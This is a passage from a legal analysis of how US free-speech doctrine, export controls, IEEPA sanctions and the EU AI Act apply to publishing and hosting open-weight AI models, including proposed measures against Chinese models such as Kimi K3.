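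Paradis has a good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the bytes of a digital photograph either, and both carry protected speech. The comparison works less well for a model's output, because a disc player reproduces the song that the musician recorded, while a model produces new text that its developer may never have imagined. Paradis acknowledges this difference but doubts that existing doctrine makes it relevant. The Third Circuit has since asked what a particular use of code communicates, which gives a reason the difference might matter.

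Paradis also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choice of which posts to show as expression. A company that curates training data also makes choices, but it doesn't present the resulting collection to anyone. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decisions to an AI tool.

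Paradis limits his argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model gets only whatever protection scientific data get. The free-speech argument may therefore be weaker for the models that raise the most specific worries about pathogens than for chatbots.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein take a middle position in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They regard AI systems as tools that people can use for expression or for other things, and they argue that tools for expression get some protection, though less than speech itself. This view fits how people use models and has some support in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state had singled out the press, even though it was taxing ink and paper rather than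 speech. A control on every large model, including those that design proteins, would look less like that tax than a control on chatbots alone would.

Mark and Scher think algorithms are probably protected as speech and weights probably are not, which is nearly the opposite of Paradis's view. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, their publisher presents the paper as a starting point for further work and says the subject is outside its own expertise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, extends the slogan "code is speech" to AI models. The slogan goes further than the cases, since even *Junger*, the most protective of them, depended on programmers being able to read what Junger wrote.

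The government's positions in export law and constitutional law conflict. To control weights as "technology", BIS has to call them information, which resembles speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court wrote that creating and spreading information is speech. The Third Circuit dismissed that statement as unnecessary to the decision in *Sorrell*, and compared code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as products. Weights are like such charts in one respect, because users rely on them to get something done without understanding how they work.

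A judge may well avoid the debate by assuming that the First Amendment applies and then upholding the law, as the judge did in *Karn*. The Supreme Court took the same approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law barring American companies from distributing the app while a Chinese company controlled it. A court will therefore most likely apply intermediate scrutiny to controls on weights, either because it finds some expression in them or because it prefers not to decide whether there is any.

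### The rights of people who download

The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the Post Office to hold foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The senders were abroad, so the Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material.

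Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues from such cases that Americans have a right to receive what AI models write, whatever its source. Salib, in a law review article, describes an emerging scholarly consensus that AI outputs are protected, but he rejects it, arguing that a model's answers are not best understood as anyone's protected speech. If he is right, a right to receive speech may not cover those answers.

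Even if Barthold is right about outputs, a right to read a model's answers is not necessarily a right to possess its weights. Rozenshtein points out that most users reach models through the cloud. But a provider can withdraw hosted access, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A hosted service also cannot fully replace the weights for a user who needs to keep questions private or change how the model answers. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, argues for open models partly as a user of them, and maintains that the First Amendment limits restrictions on using them as well as publishing them.

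*Lamont* would help Americans most against a ban on downloading Chinese models that was based on the opinions those models express, and less against one based on hidden security flaws. Foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights, so a user in Berlin could not bring a First Amendment claim, but the laboratory releasing the model could still assert its own right to communicate with that user. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), a case about certificates for educational films, the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that Americans lose First Amendment protection when their audience is abroad.

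### A ban on publication

If Congress made it a crime to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the law would punish laboratories after publication without requiring official review beforehand, so it would not be a prior restraint in the strict sense. A court would probably consider the threshold content-neutral, because it depends on the amount of computation used in training and applies regardless of what the model outputs. The ban would then face intermediate scrutiny.

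Preventing biological attacks and cyberattacks is plainly an important interest, but the government would have a harder time showing that the ban serves it. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court required evidence that a restriction will in fact reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". Such evidence would be difficult to produce while comparable Chinese models are free to download. Karn made a similar argument about his book and lost because the judge deferred to the executive branch, and a court today might defer again.

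The ban would also cover many harmless models. Congress could instead ban only models that can give effective help with tasks such as making nerve agents. A narrower ban would fit the government's purpose better, but challengers could argue that it targets content. The government would cite *Corley* and reply that the ban targets what the model can do. This reply is stronger for a model that operates laboratory equipment than for one that explains chemistry in English, because the same explanation from a person would be ordinary speech.

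A control on releasing weights might survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard and still upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. But that law covered only help given under a group's direction or in coordination with it, and left people free to speak independently. Posting weights publicly is much closer to independent speech.

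### A licence before publication

A licensing requirement can be more vulnerable in court than a ban, even though it is milder because the laboratory might get permission. The *Bernstein* majority quoted the Supreme Court's warning that even where the government may prohibit a manner of speaking, it may not make that speech depend on an official's "boundless discretion". Unlike a ban, which applies to everybody, a licensing requirement lets officials favour developers who are cooperative or politically friendly.

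The majority faulted the EAR of the 1990s for letting officials refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". It also cited evidence that software vendors had stopped criticising the export rules for fear of upsetting the officials who decided their applications. An AI developer that needs the government's approval for its next model has the same reason to avoid criticising the rules.

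The usual safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection. As the Ninth Circuit summarised the rule in *Bernstein*, a valid scheme needs three things:

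- the restraint lasts only for a specified, brief period;
- a court can review it quickly;
- the censor has to go to court to stop the speech, and has to prove the case there.

The encryption rules failed on free-speech grounds because they set no firm deadline for a final decision and ruled out judicial review of it. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time".

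A letter from BIS requiring a licence for the California laboratory's weights would have much the same faults. BIS would presume denial and would never have to go to court, and ECRA's exemption from APA review further weakens the government's case. The laboratory could still bring a constitutional claim, but that right does not guarantee the prompt decision that *Freedman* requires.

*Freedman* might not protect the laboratory. If a court considers weights purely functional, the government may license them as it licenses machine tools. Even if they are partly speech, the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a content-neutral permit system for events in parks did not need all of *Freedman*'s procedures, but did need clear standards and a way to challenge refusals in court. A licence that depends only on training operations and a security checklist might qualify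 for that lighter treatment, but one that depends on the content of the model's outputs probably would not.

Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime seems sensible, because they are a small burden compared with losing the whole system in court. A statute could list the capabilities that justify refusal, give officials 30 days to test the model, and allow publication unless the government obtains a court order by a fixed date. The government would find the court-order requirement hardest to accept, because its evidence might be classified and a judge would have to assess it within weeks. But courts already handle classified evidence in surveillance and terrorism cases, and a developer who spent months training a model can usually wait a few more weeks to release it.

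### A duty to notify

Under a notice rule, the laboratory tells the government what it is about to publish and then publishes it. Such a rule already applies to encryption source code that uses non-standard cryptography. If the laboratory may post the weights as soon as it has sent the notice, the rule does not restrain its speech, even if weights count as speech. A waiting period would partly restrain it, and would amount to a licence requirement if officials could extend the period or object without going to court.

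A notice rule does compel the laboratory to speak, but how serious that objection is depends on what it must say and to whom. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money raised reached the charity. But it accepted that the state could generally require fundraisers to file the same figures and then publish them itself. A short report to BIS giving a model's name, size and release date resembles that filing, while a duty to warn the public that a model is dangerous resembles the required speech to donors.

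Several transparency laws require more than a name and a date. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, consider California an early test case for whether states can make AI companies disclose information. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a requirement's prospects in court can depend heavily on whether a judge classes it as commercial speech and, if so, which test applies. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements, the government can fairly easily require purely factual and uncontroversial statements. The other test, from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), is a form of intermediate scrutiny. A laboratory required to describe its own model's catastrophic risks could argue that the description is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

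### Whether giving weights away helps

Releasing weights without charge does little to make them speech. The First Amendment protects books, films and newspapers that people sell for profit, so any protection a laboratory has for its model does not depend on whether it charges. Bernstein and Junger were academics who wanted to share their work, but the judges in their cases relied on how programmers use source code, not on the work being free. New Jersey's gun-file law covers distribution "whether for pecuniary gain or not", and the Third Circuit attached no importance to that phrase.

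Free release can still be useful evidence of the expressive purpose that the laboratory must show under the Third Circuit's test. Its case is stronger if it published the weights with a paper, training records and an invitation to check the results. A company that posts undocumented weights to win customers for its hosting service has less evidence of such a purpose, even if the download is free.

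Whether a developer sells anything matters most when the government compels disclosure. The lenient *Zauderer* test applies to commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a transaction. A non-profit laboratory that sells nothing can argue that its statements about its model are not commercial, and that a law dictating them must pass strict scrutiny. That argument would be much harder for a company that advertises paid access to the same model.

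## Sanctions law and the exemption for informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions statute, lets a president freeze a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it, but not stop the import or export of "informational materials". This exemption may help open-weight developers more than the First Amendment does. Published weights probably qualify, although no court has ruled on them. If they do, sanctions could cut a company like Moonshot off from American customers and payments, but could not lawfully stop Americans from downloading its models.

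### What a president can block

To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* allows the president to block, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, usually exercises this power by putting people and companies on a list. Americans must freeze a listed company's property and may not trade with it or provide it services.

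Anyone who wilfully violates these rules risks up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum, originally $250,000, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum applies even to a transaction worth nothing, so a violator can be fined for something given away for free.

The California laboratory has to consider sanctions even though the EAR do not cover its published weights. OFAC separately bans Americans from supplying goods, technology or services to Iran, and someone in Iran will download the file. IEEPA exempts donations of articles meant to relieve human suffering, such as food and medicine, and personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Neither exemption fits the public release of a powerful model well, so the laboratory depends on the exemption for informational materials.

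### The Berman Amendment

Before 1988, the Treasury could keep out magazines and books from embargoed countries on the grounds that it was only stopping money from reaching hostile governments. It nominally allowed imports of Cuban publications, for example, but required buyers to pay into blocked American accounts that Cuban sellers could not use. Congress ended this with the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from regulating trade in informational materials "directly or indirectly".

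The Treasury read the amendment narrowly and excluded anything intangible, such as a broadcast. In 1990 a federal judge in New York accepted that reading and let the Treasury stop the owner of the ABC network from buying television rights to the Pan American Games in Havana for $8.7 million. Congress responded in 1994 by extending the exemption to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and adding CD-ROMs to the list of examples, so downloads can qualify as well as discs. The exemption also applies "whether commercial or otherwise", so it treats free releases and sales alike.

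The exemption has an exception for exports that the government controls under certain provisions of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed those provisions in 2018, when it passed ECRA. The government would argue that controls under ECRA replaced them, and a challenger would argue that the exception now refers to a law that no longer exists. This dispute does not affect a Chinese model entering the United States, because the exception covers only exports.

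### Software made for one customer

Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, sold ChemPlan, a program that combined a database of chemical processes with a tool for estimating production costs. Iran's state petrochemical company bought a subscription for $64,000 in 1997 and signed a new licence for $270,000 in 2008. A jury convicted Amirnazmi of violating the sanctions on Iran, among other crimes, and he received four years in prison.

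In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld Amirnazmi's convictions. Judge Scirica explained that software can count as informational material under OFAC's rules, but not if it was "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction. A technician had testified that Amirnazmi tailored each copy of the ChemPlan software to the customer, and users could enter their own figures to test different scenarios. The court distinguished standard products that circulate widely, which OFAC may not regulate, from products made to one buyer's specifications, which it may.

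That distinction comes from OFAC's regulation, not from the statute. The court accepted it under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) but left earlier decisions in place, so *Amirnazmi* still binds courts in the Third Circuit. A judge in California, outside that circuit, would have to decide independently whether the statute supports OFAC's rule.

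### The TikTok injunctions

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Commerce Department then banned app stores from distributing the app and American companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic. The government argued that it was prohibiting only deals between businesses and not restricting what users posted.

Nichols (2020), in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, rejected that argument in September and blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to start. The judge pointed out that the exemption covers commercial materials and forbids both direct and indirect regulation. The government warned that this reading would leave a president unable to stop a foreign government from dominating the country's data services. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the whole set of bans in a case brought by TikTok users. According to ASIL Insights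 (2021), she relied on the bans' effect of preventing people from exchanging material on the app.

Nichols took a somewhat narrower approach in December, when he blocked the remaining bans in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020). He asked what the government was trying to control. He compared the case with *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which a dealer in Cuban posters challenged limits on travel to Cuba. Those limits made it harder to buy posters, but they were lawful because their purpose was to deprive Cuba of money. The TikTok bans differed because the government's own documents said they were meant to stop Chinese propaganda and to keep users' data, which included their text, images and video, from China.

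The two tests could produce different results for an open model. If a president forbade American companies to host Kimi K3, a challenger could argue under Beetlestone's test that the ban stops Americans from receiving the text the model generates. Under Nichols' December test, the president's reasons would matter. A ban meant to keep out Chinese propaganda would indirectly regulate information, but one meant to punish the theft of trade secrets might burden it only incidentally. A challenger would need neither argument if the weights are themselves informational materials, because the ban would then regulate their import directly.

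President Biden revoked the TikTok order in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled. In 2024, Congress passed the law that the Supreme Court later upheld in *TikTok v. Garland*. IEEPA's exemption does not bind Congress, so it can restrict a foreign product that a president acting under IEEPA cannot. The 2024 law probably does not cover model weights, since it concerns apps and websites where users create accounts and share content.

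### Whether released weights qualify

There is a good argument that weights are informational materials. The statute protects "any information", and its examples include CD-ROMs, which often carry data and programs. BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, so it would also be awkward for the government to deny that they are information. *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, a definition from the Treasury's sanctions on drug traffickers, excludes certain export-controlled items, including software that is "not publicly available". This suggests that software anyone can obtain may qualify.

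The main objection is that nearly all the examples in the statute are things that people read, watch or listen to. Rozenshtein argued in the free speech debate that weights mainly make machines act, and that view would support a narrow reading here too. But the list is not exhaustive, and the court in *Amirnazmi* accepted that software can qualify even though it also makes machines act.

A file that a developer has posted is also complete, and everyone who downloads it gets the same weights, which favours exemption under *Amirnazmi*. The government could reply that a language model, like ChemPlan, produces new results from whatever the user enters. But if that were enough to defeat the exemption, almost no useful program would qualify, and the appeals court put more weight on ChemPlan's tailoring.

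The exemption gives less protection to other ways of supplying a model. If the California laboratory fine-tuned its model for an Iranian ministry, it would be making a product for one customer. If an American company paid a sanctioned laboratory in advance for its next model, it would be buying something that does not yet exist. A hosted model raises a similar problem because its answers do not exist when the customer signs up.

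OFAC also refuses to exempt the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing material. In 2003 it ruled that American publishers could violate the sanctions by correcting grammar and reordering sentences in Iranian manuscripts. It allowed ordinary copy-editing the next year after meeting publishers. An American engineer who repaired a fault in a sanctioned company's model at its request would probably violate the sanctions. An engineer who fine-tuned a downloaded copy and sent nothing back would have a much better defence, because the company would receive no service.

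### Who owns a released copy

IEEPA's blocking power applies only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. The leading case concerns Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide where each payment came from. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and OFAC put it on the sanctions list in 2022. Two years earlier, its developers had permanently given up the ability to change or remove the main programs.

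In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC could not block those programs. The court reasoned that property must be ownable, and that ownership normally includes a right to exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from these programs, which kept running despite the sanctions. The court also rejected the Treasury's arguments that the programs were contracts or services, and it did not defer to OFAC's definition of property. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

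As with the Tornado Cash programs, the developer cannot recall released weights, but whoever holds a copy of a weight file controls that copy. A student who downloads Kimi K3 can alter it, delete it or refuse to share it. The better argument is therefore that the student's copy is property that belongs to the student, so there may be no foreign interest for a president to block.

Moonshot requires separate agreements from large hosting businesses, which weakens that argument because a right to payment under such an agreement is plainly property. If copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful, Moonshot also has an interest in every copy. The court in *Van Loon* distinguished the Tornado Cash programs from copyrights and patents, which people can own. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the reasoning would not apply to a network over which someone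 keeps some control. Moonshot has that kind of control over its Hugging Face page, where it can replace or remove the files, but not over copies that other people have already made.

### The exemption and the Anthropic letter

Legion LegalTech tried to use the exemption against an export control in its lawsuit over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion's complaint treated Fable 5 and its answers as informational materials. The lawsuit ended without a ruling.

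One reply is that the Commerce Department relied on ECRA and the EAR, not on IEEPA. ECRA has no general exemption for informational materials, and the essay describes the Berman Amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. This reply is valid for the part of the letter based on section 744.22, the military intelligence rule.

It fails for the other part because section 4817, the provision on emerging technologies, bars controls on anything that IEEPA's exemption protects. Legion therefore had a real argument against one of the letter's two grounds. Legion would still have had to show that a hosted model is informational material, which is harder than showing it for a file anyone can download.

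An open-weight developer could make better use of section 4817. If BIS tried to control the developer's weights as an emerging technology, the developer could argue that they are a finished product, identical for every recipient. BIS could avoid this argument by using its broader powers under ECRA instead.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the majority separated the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2026) similarly describes the decision as depending on the statute's phrase "regulate . . . importation".

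The ruling bars a president from using IEEPA to impose tariffs on Chinese models, but it does little to protect them from a ban, because the statute expressly allows a president to block foreign property and "prohibit" its import. Somewhat oddly, a president may therefore be able to ban a product but not impose even a small tariff on it.

The decision may encourage judges to read IEEPA's words closely, as the courts did in the TikTok and Tornado Cash cases, although it did not concern the exemption for informational materials. That possibility and the end of *Chevron* deference make it riskier for the government to rely on OFAC's narrow reading of the exemption.

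### Proposals against Chinese models

Most of the recent American proposals followed the announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. According to Truth on the Market, he also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that distillation could lead to sanctions if it amounted to intellectual property theft.

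In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. Sharma reported in September that the administration was also considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Seven senators had asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise those models, comparing them to the Huawei equipment that Congress had paid to remove from American telephone networks.

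Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, but Anthropic did not. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban" on open-weight models but supports measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones. The article argues that such a policy could let the government ban Chinese models based on unproven accusations while approving open models from other countries. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

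The restrictions that had become law by September were much narrower than most of these proposals. Sharma found that every limit Congress had enacted worked through the government's own purchasing. The annual defence act passed in December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The government generally does not need IEEPA to choose what it buys, and a company that does not sell to the government can ignore these limits.

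| Measure | Last reported status | Legal power needed | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | Enacted December 2025 | Congress's control over military spending | Covers only the Pentagon |
| Restrict Chinese models in federal contracts | Some limits enacted by September 2026 | Congress's control over federal purchasing | Covers only government suppliers |
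| Put Moonshot on the Entity List | Under consideration September 2026 | ECRA, which already allows it | Does not restrict downloads |
| Block Moonshot's property | Under consideration September 2026 | IEEPA and a declared emergency | The exemption, and Moonshot's doubtful interest in released copies |
| Make companies liable for hosting | Under consideration September 2026 | IEEPA or a new statute | The exemption under IEEPA, the First Amendment under either |

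The Entity List is the easiest of these measures to use against Moonshot, but it covers only what Americans send to a company, so listing Moonshot would not stop American companies from using its models. Some reports suggest otherwise. SiliconANGLE, for example, says an earlier plan to list several Chinese laboratories would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

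The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which covers foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets, could also support sanctions for distillation. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That may well be fraud, but it is less clearly trade secret theft, because Anthropic sells the model's answers to its customers.

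### Liability for hosting platforms

A rule against hosting would be the most effective way to make Chinese weights harder to find. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, supports bans on models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that most people would get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which American law can reach. A determined user could still find a copy abroad, but a ban can reduce ordinary use. Such bans would first require assessments that cover open models, and the government's voluntary review apparently excludes them.

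If the Treasury put Moonshot on OFAC's list, Hugging Face would probably have to close the company's account or stop providing paid services to it. A cloud company could no longer pay Moonshot for permission to sell access to Kimi K3. Both the services and the payments would be dealings with a sanctioned company, although either business could argue that the exemption protects a transaction needed to distribute the weights. It would be harder to punish Hugging Face for hosting a copy uploaded by an American user, because Moonshot would receive nothing and might have no legal interest in the file.

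An executive order imposing liability on hosts could build on Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019 to control foreign communications technology. Commerce used its authority under that order in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. But the 2019 order also rests mainly on IEEPA, so the exemption would apply to a host-liability order in the same way. The 2020 TikTok bans relied on the same emergency declaration, and Judge Nichols blocked the ban on hosting.

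The government would have its strongest case against a hosted service that sent users' prompts to China. Commerce could forbid that transfer for security reasons without banning the weights, but it would need to avoid repeating its mistake with TikTok, when it described users' messages as the thing it wanted to control. Weights that an American company runs on its own computers do not by themselves send anything to Moonshot.

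Hosts might also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provides. It could help against some civil claims, but it does not block federal criminal prosecutions, and Congress could pass a new hosting law to which it does not apply.

Such a law would also have to define "Chinese model". The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs one on local servers, a version that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. If the law covered only Moonshot's original file, a host could replace it with a slightly modified copy. If it covered every descendant, hosts would need to trace each model's ancestry, which its developers may not have recorded, and an American start-up that built on Moonshot's weights could lose the right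 to distribute its own work.

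## Free release and "commercial activity" in EU product law

EU product law applies to free products as well as paid ones, but only if someone supplies them in the course of a "commercial activity". A developer's reasons for giving a model away therefore matter more in Europe than in the United States. A company's free release nearly always counts as commercial, and a student's normally does not. The California laboratory's release is a borderline case, though the European Commission would probably treat it as commercial. The laboratory would then have to document, test and monitor the model, which is too large for the open-source exemption, but it would not need a licence to publish. These rules cover supply inside the EU, while the separate dual-use regulation covers exports from it.

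### Supply in a business-related context

EU laws on products as different as toys, lifts and software all apply when a supplier makes a product available on the market. This means providing it to others in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays for it. The first such supply is called placing on the market, and most duties start then.

The main explanation of "commercial activity" is in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). The guide describes it as providing goods "in a business related context", and a gift can count as supply. Non-profit organisations can also act in such a context, depending on how regularly they supply goods, the product's characteristics, the supplier's intentions and similar factors. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should in principle not count as commercial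 activity.

A charity that gives away a few repaired laptops once a year is probably outside EU product law, but one that supplies hundreds of schools every month and runs a help desk looks much more like a business, even if the schools pay nothing.

The California laboratory resembles the second charity if it publishes a new model every few months. The characteristics of its product also suggest a business context. A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations takes about 200 million hours on an Nvidia H100, or about $400 million at $2 an hour, and the resulting model is useful to almost any company. The laboratory's intentions are less clear, because it wants to support research but also chose a licence that encourages companies to use the model commercially.

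The laboratory could argue instead that it does not target Europe. Under the Blue Guide, an online offer counts as making a product available on the EU market only if the supplier directs its activities to an EU country in some way, which depends on the facts. The argument is weak for a download page that serves users in the EU as readily as users elsewhere.

### Economic activity in competition law

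The Court of Justice has considered a similar question in competition law, which binds "undertakings". In *Höfner and Elser v Macrotron* (C-41/90, 1991), it defined an undertaking as any entity engaged in an economic activity, regardless of its legal status or financing. The case concerned Germany's public employment office, which found people jobs largely without charge and was funded by contributions from employers and workers. The Court held that this was an economic activity because job placement had not always been carried out by public bodies and did not have to be.

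*MOTOE* (C-49/07, 2008) concerned a Greek motoring club that organised motorcycle races and also had a say in whether the authorities let others hold them. The Court held that the club could be an undertaking even though it was a non-profit, because its races competed with those of for-profit organisers.

In *FENIN* (C-205/03 P, 2006), the Court held that whether buying goods is an economic activity depends on what the buyer uses them for. Companies that sold medical supplies had complained that the bodies running Spain's public health system paid them late. The health system used the supplies to treat patients free of charge on the basis of social solidarity, which was not an economic activity, so buying them was not one either. On this reasoning, buying chips does not make the California laboratory an undertaking, but offering a model might.

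A free model competes with other companies' paid models, so *MOTOE* suggests that offering one is an economic activity. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about free marijuana in *Raich*. But for universities and research institutes, the Commission's rules on state aid for research treat the wide sharing of research results as non-economic if it is open to everyone on equal terms, and they mention open software as an example.

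These cases probably apply only in part to product law, which uses a different phrase. The Blue Guide also makes the supplier's intentions relevant, whereas the lack of a profit motive made no difference in *MOTOE*. If competing with paid products were enough to make a supply commercial, a hobbyist who released a free photo editor would have a manufacturer's duties, a result the Blue Guide is meant to avoid. The cases do support the narrower point that neither non-profit status nor a price of zero is enough to take a supplier outside the rules.

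### When a free model is on the market

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A developer becomes a "provider" by placing such a model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the developer is based.

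The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, including uploading it for the first time to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the repository.

An upload outside any commercial activity should not count, because the Act's definition requires commercial activity. The example in the guidelines does not mention this requirement and could be read as covering every upload, but the guidelines also quote the definition and refer readers to the Blue Guide. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

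The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exclusion fits a model used in one laboratory's experiments better than one published under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use the model for any purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the Act fails to account for how AI researchers work.

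A developer can keep a model off the EU market by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use there. A company that still builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider. Excluding the EU would be risky for the California laboratory, because weights released under that restriction might no longer count as "published" under the EAR.

### What the open-source exemption removes

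Article 53 of the AI Act, in the version of July 2026 shown in the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives providers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and show it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need about what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting authors who have opted out of text and data mining;
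- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The open-source exemption removes this requirement and the first two duties on the list. The other two still apply, because a developer can publish weights without revealing what data it used or whether it respected copyright.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines treat a licence as too restrictive if it limits the model to non-commercial use, bans redistribution or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires a separate agreement from large hosting businesses. The guidelines do accept narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate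 and do not discriminate, so a ban on using the model to design weapons should be acceptable.

The Act has a separate exemption for AI systems, such as a chatbot that combines a model with an interface. Its text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or have transparency duties. A student who posts an open-source chatbot may therefore still have to make sure it identifies itself as a machine, if the release counts as supply on the market.

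### Price, support and personal data

A developer loses the exemption by making money from access to the model. Under the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 103*, this includes charging a price, monetising the model through technical support or a software platform, and using personal data for most purposes. The wording is broad enough to apply to many companies that publish free models.

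The Commission reads monetisation more narrowly. Under its guidelines, a developer monetises a model if users must buy support to get it, if commercial users must pay, or if it is available only through the developer's own website, which charges a fee or shows advertisements. Selling optional services such as training courses, a premium version or a help line does not count, as long as everyone can still get and use the model for free.

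The guidelines treat collecting names and email addresses through a download form as monetisation, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A company that adds everyone who downloads its model to a marketing list could therefore lose the European exemption. Such a form should not affect the American exclusion for published material.

Commercial activity and monetisation are separate tests in the AI Act. A company that publishes a free model to improve its reputation is acting commercially, so the Act applies. But it has not monetised the model, so it can use the open-source exemption.

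### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the California laboratory used thirty times that many. The laboratory could try to show that its model is not among the most advanced. It could not rely on its added safeguards, because under the guidelines these reduce a systemic risk without changing the classification. Recital 104 of the Act also rules out relying on the open licence alone.

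All four duties in Article 53 would therefore apply, and the laboratory would need a representative in the EU. It would also have to:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends;
- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
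- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

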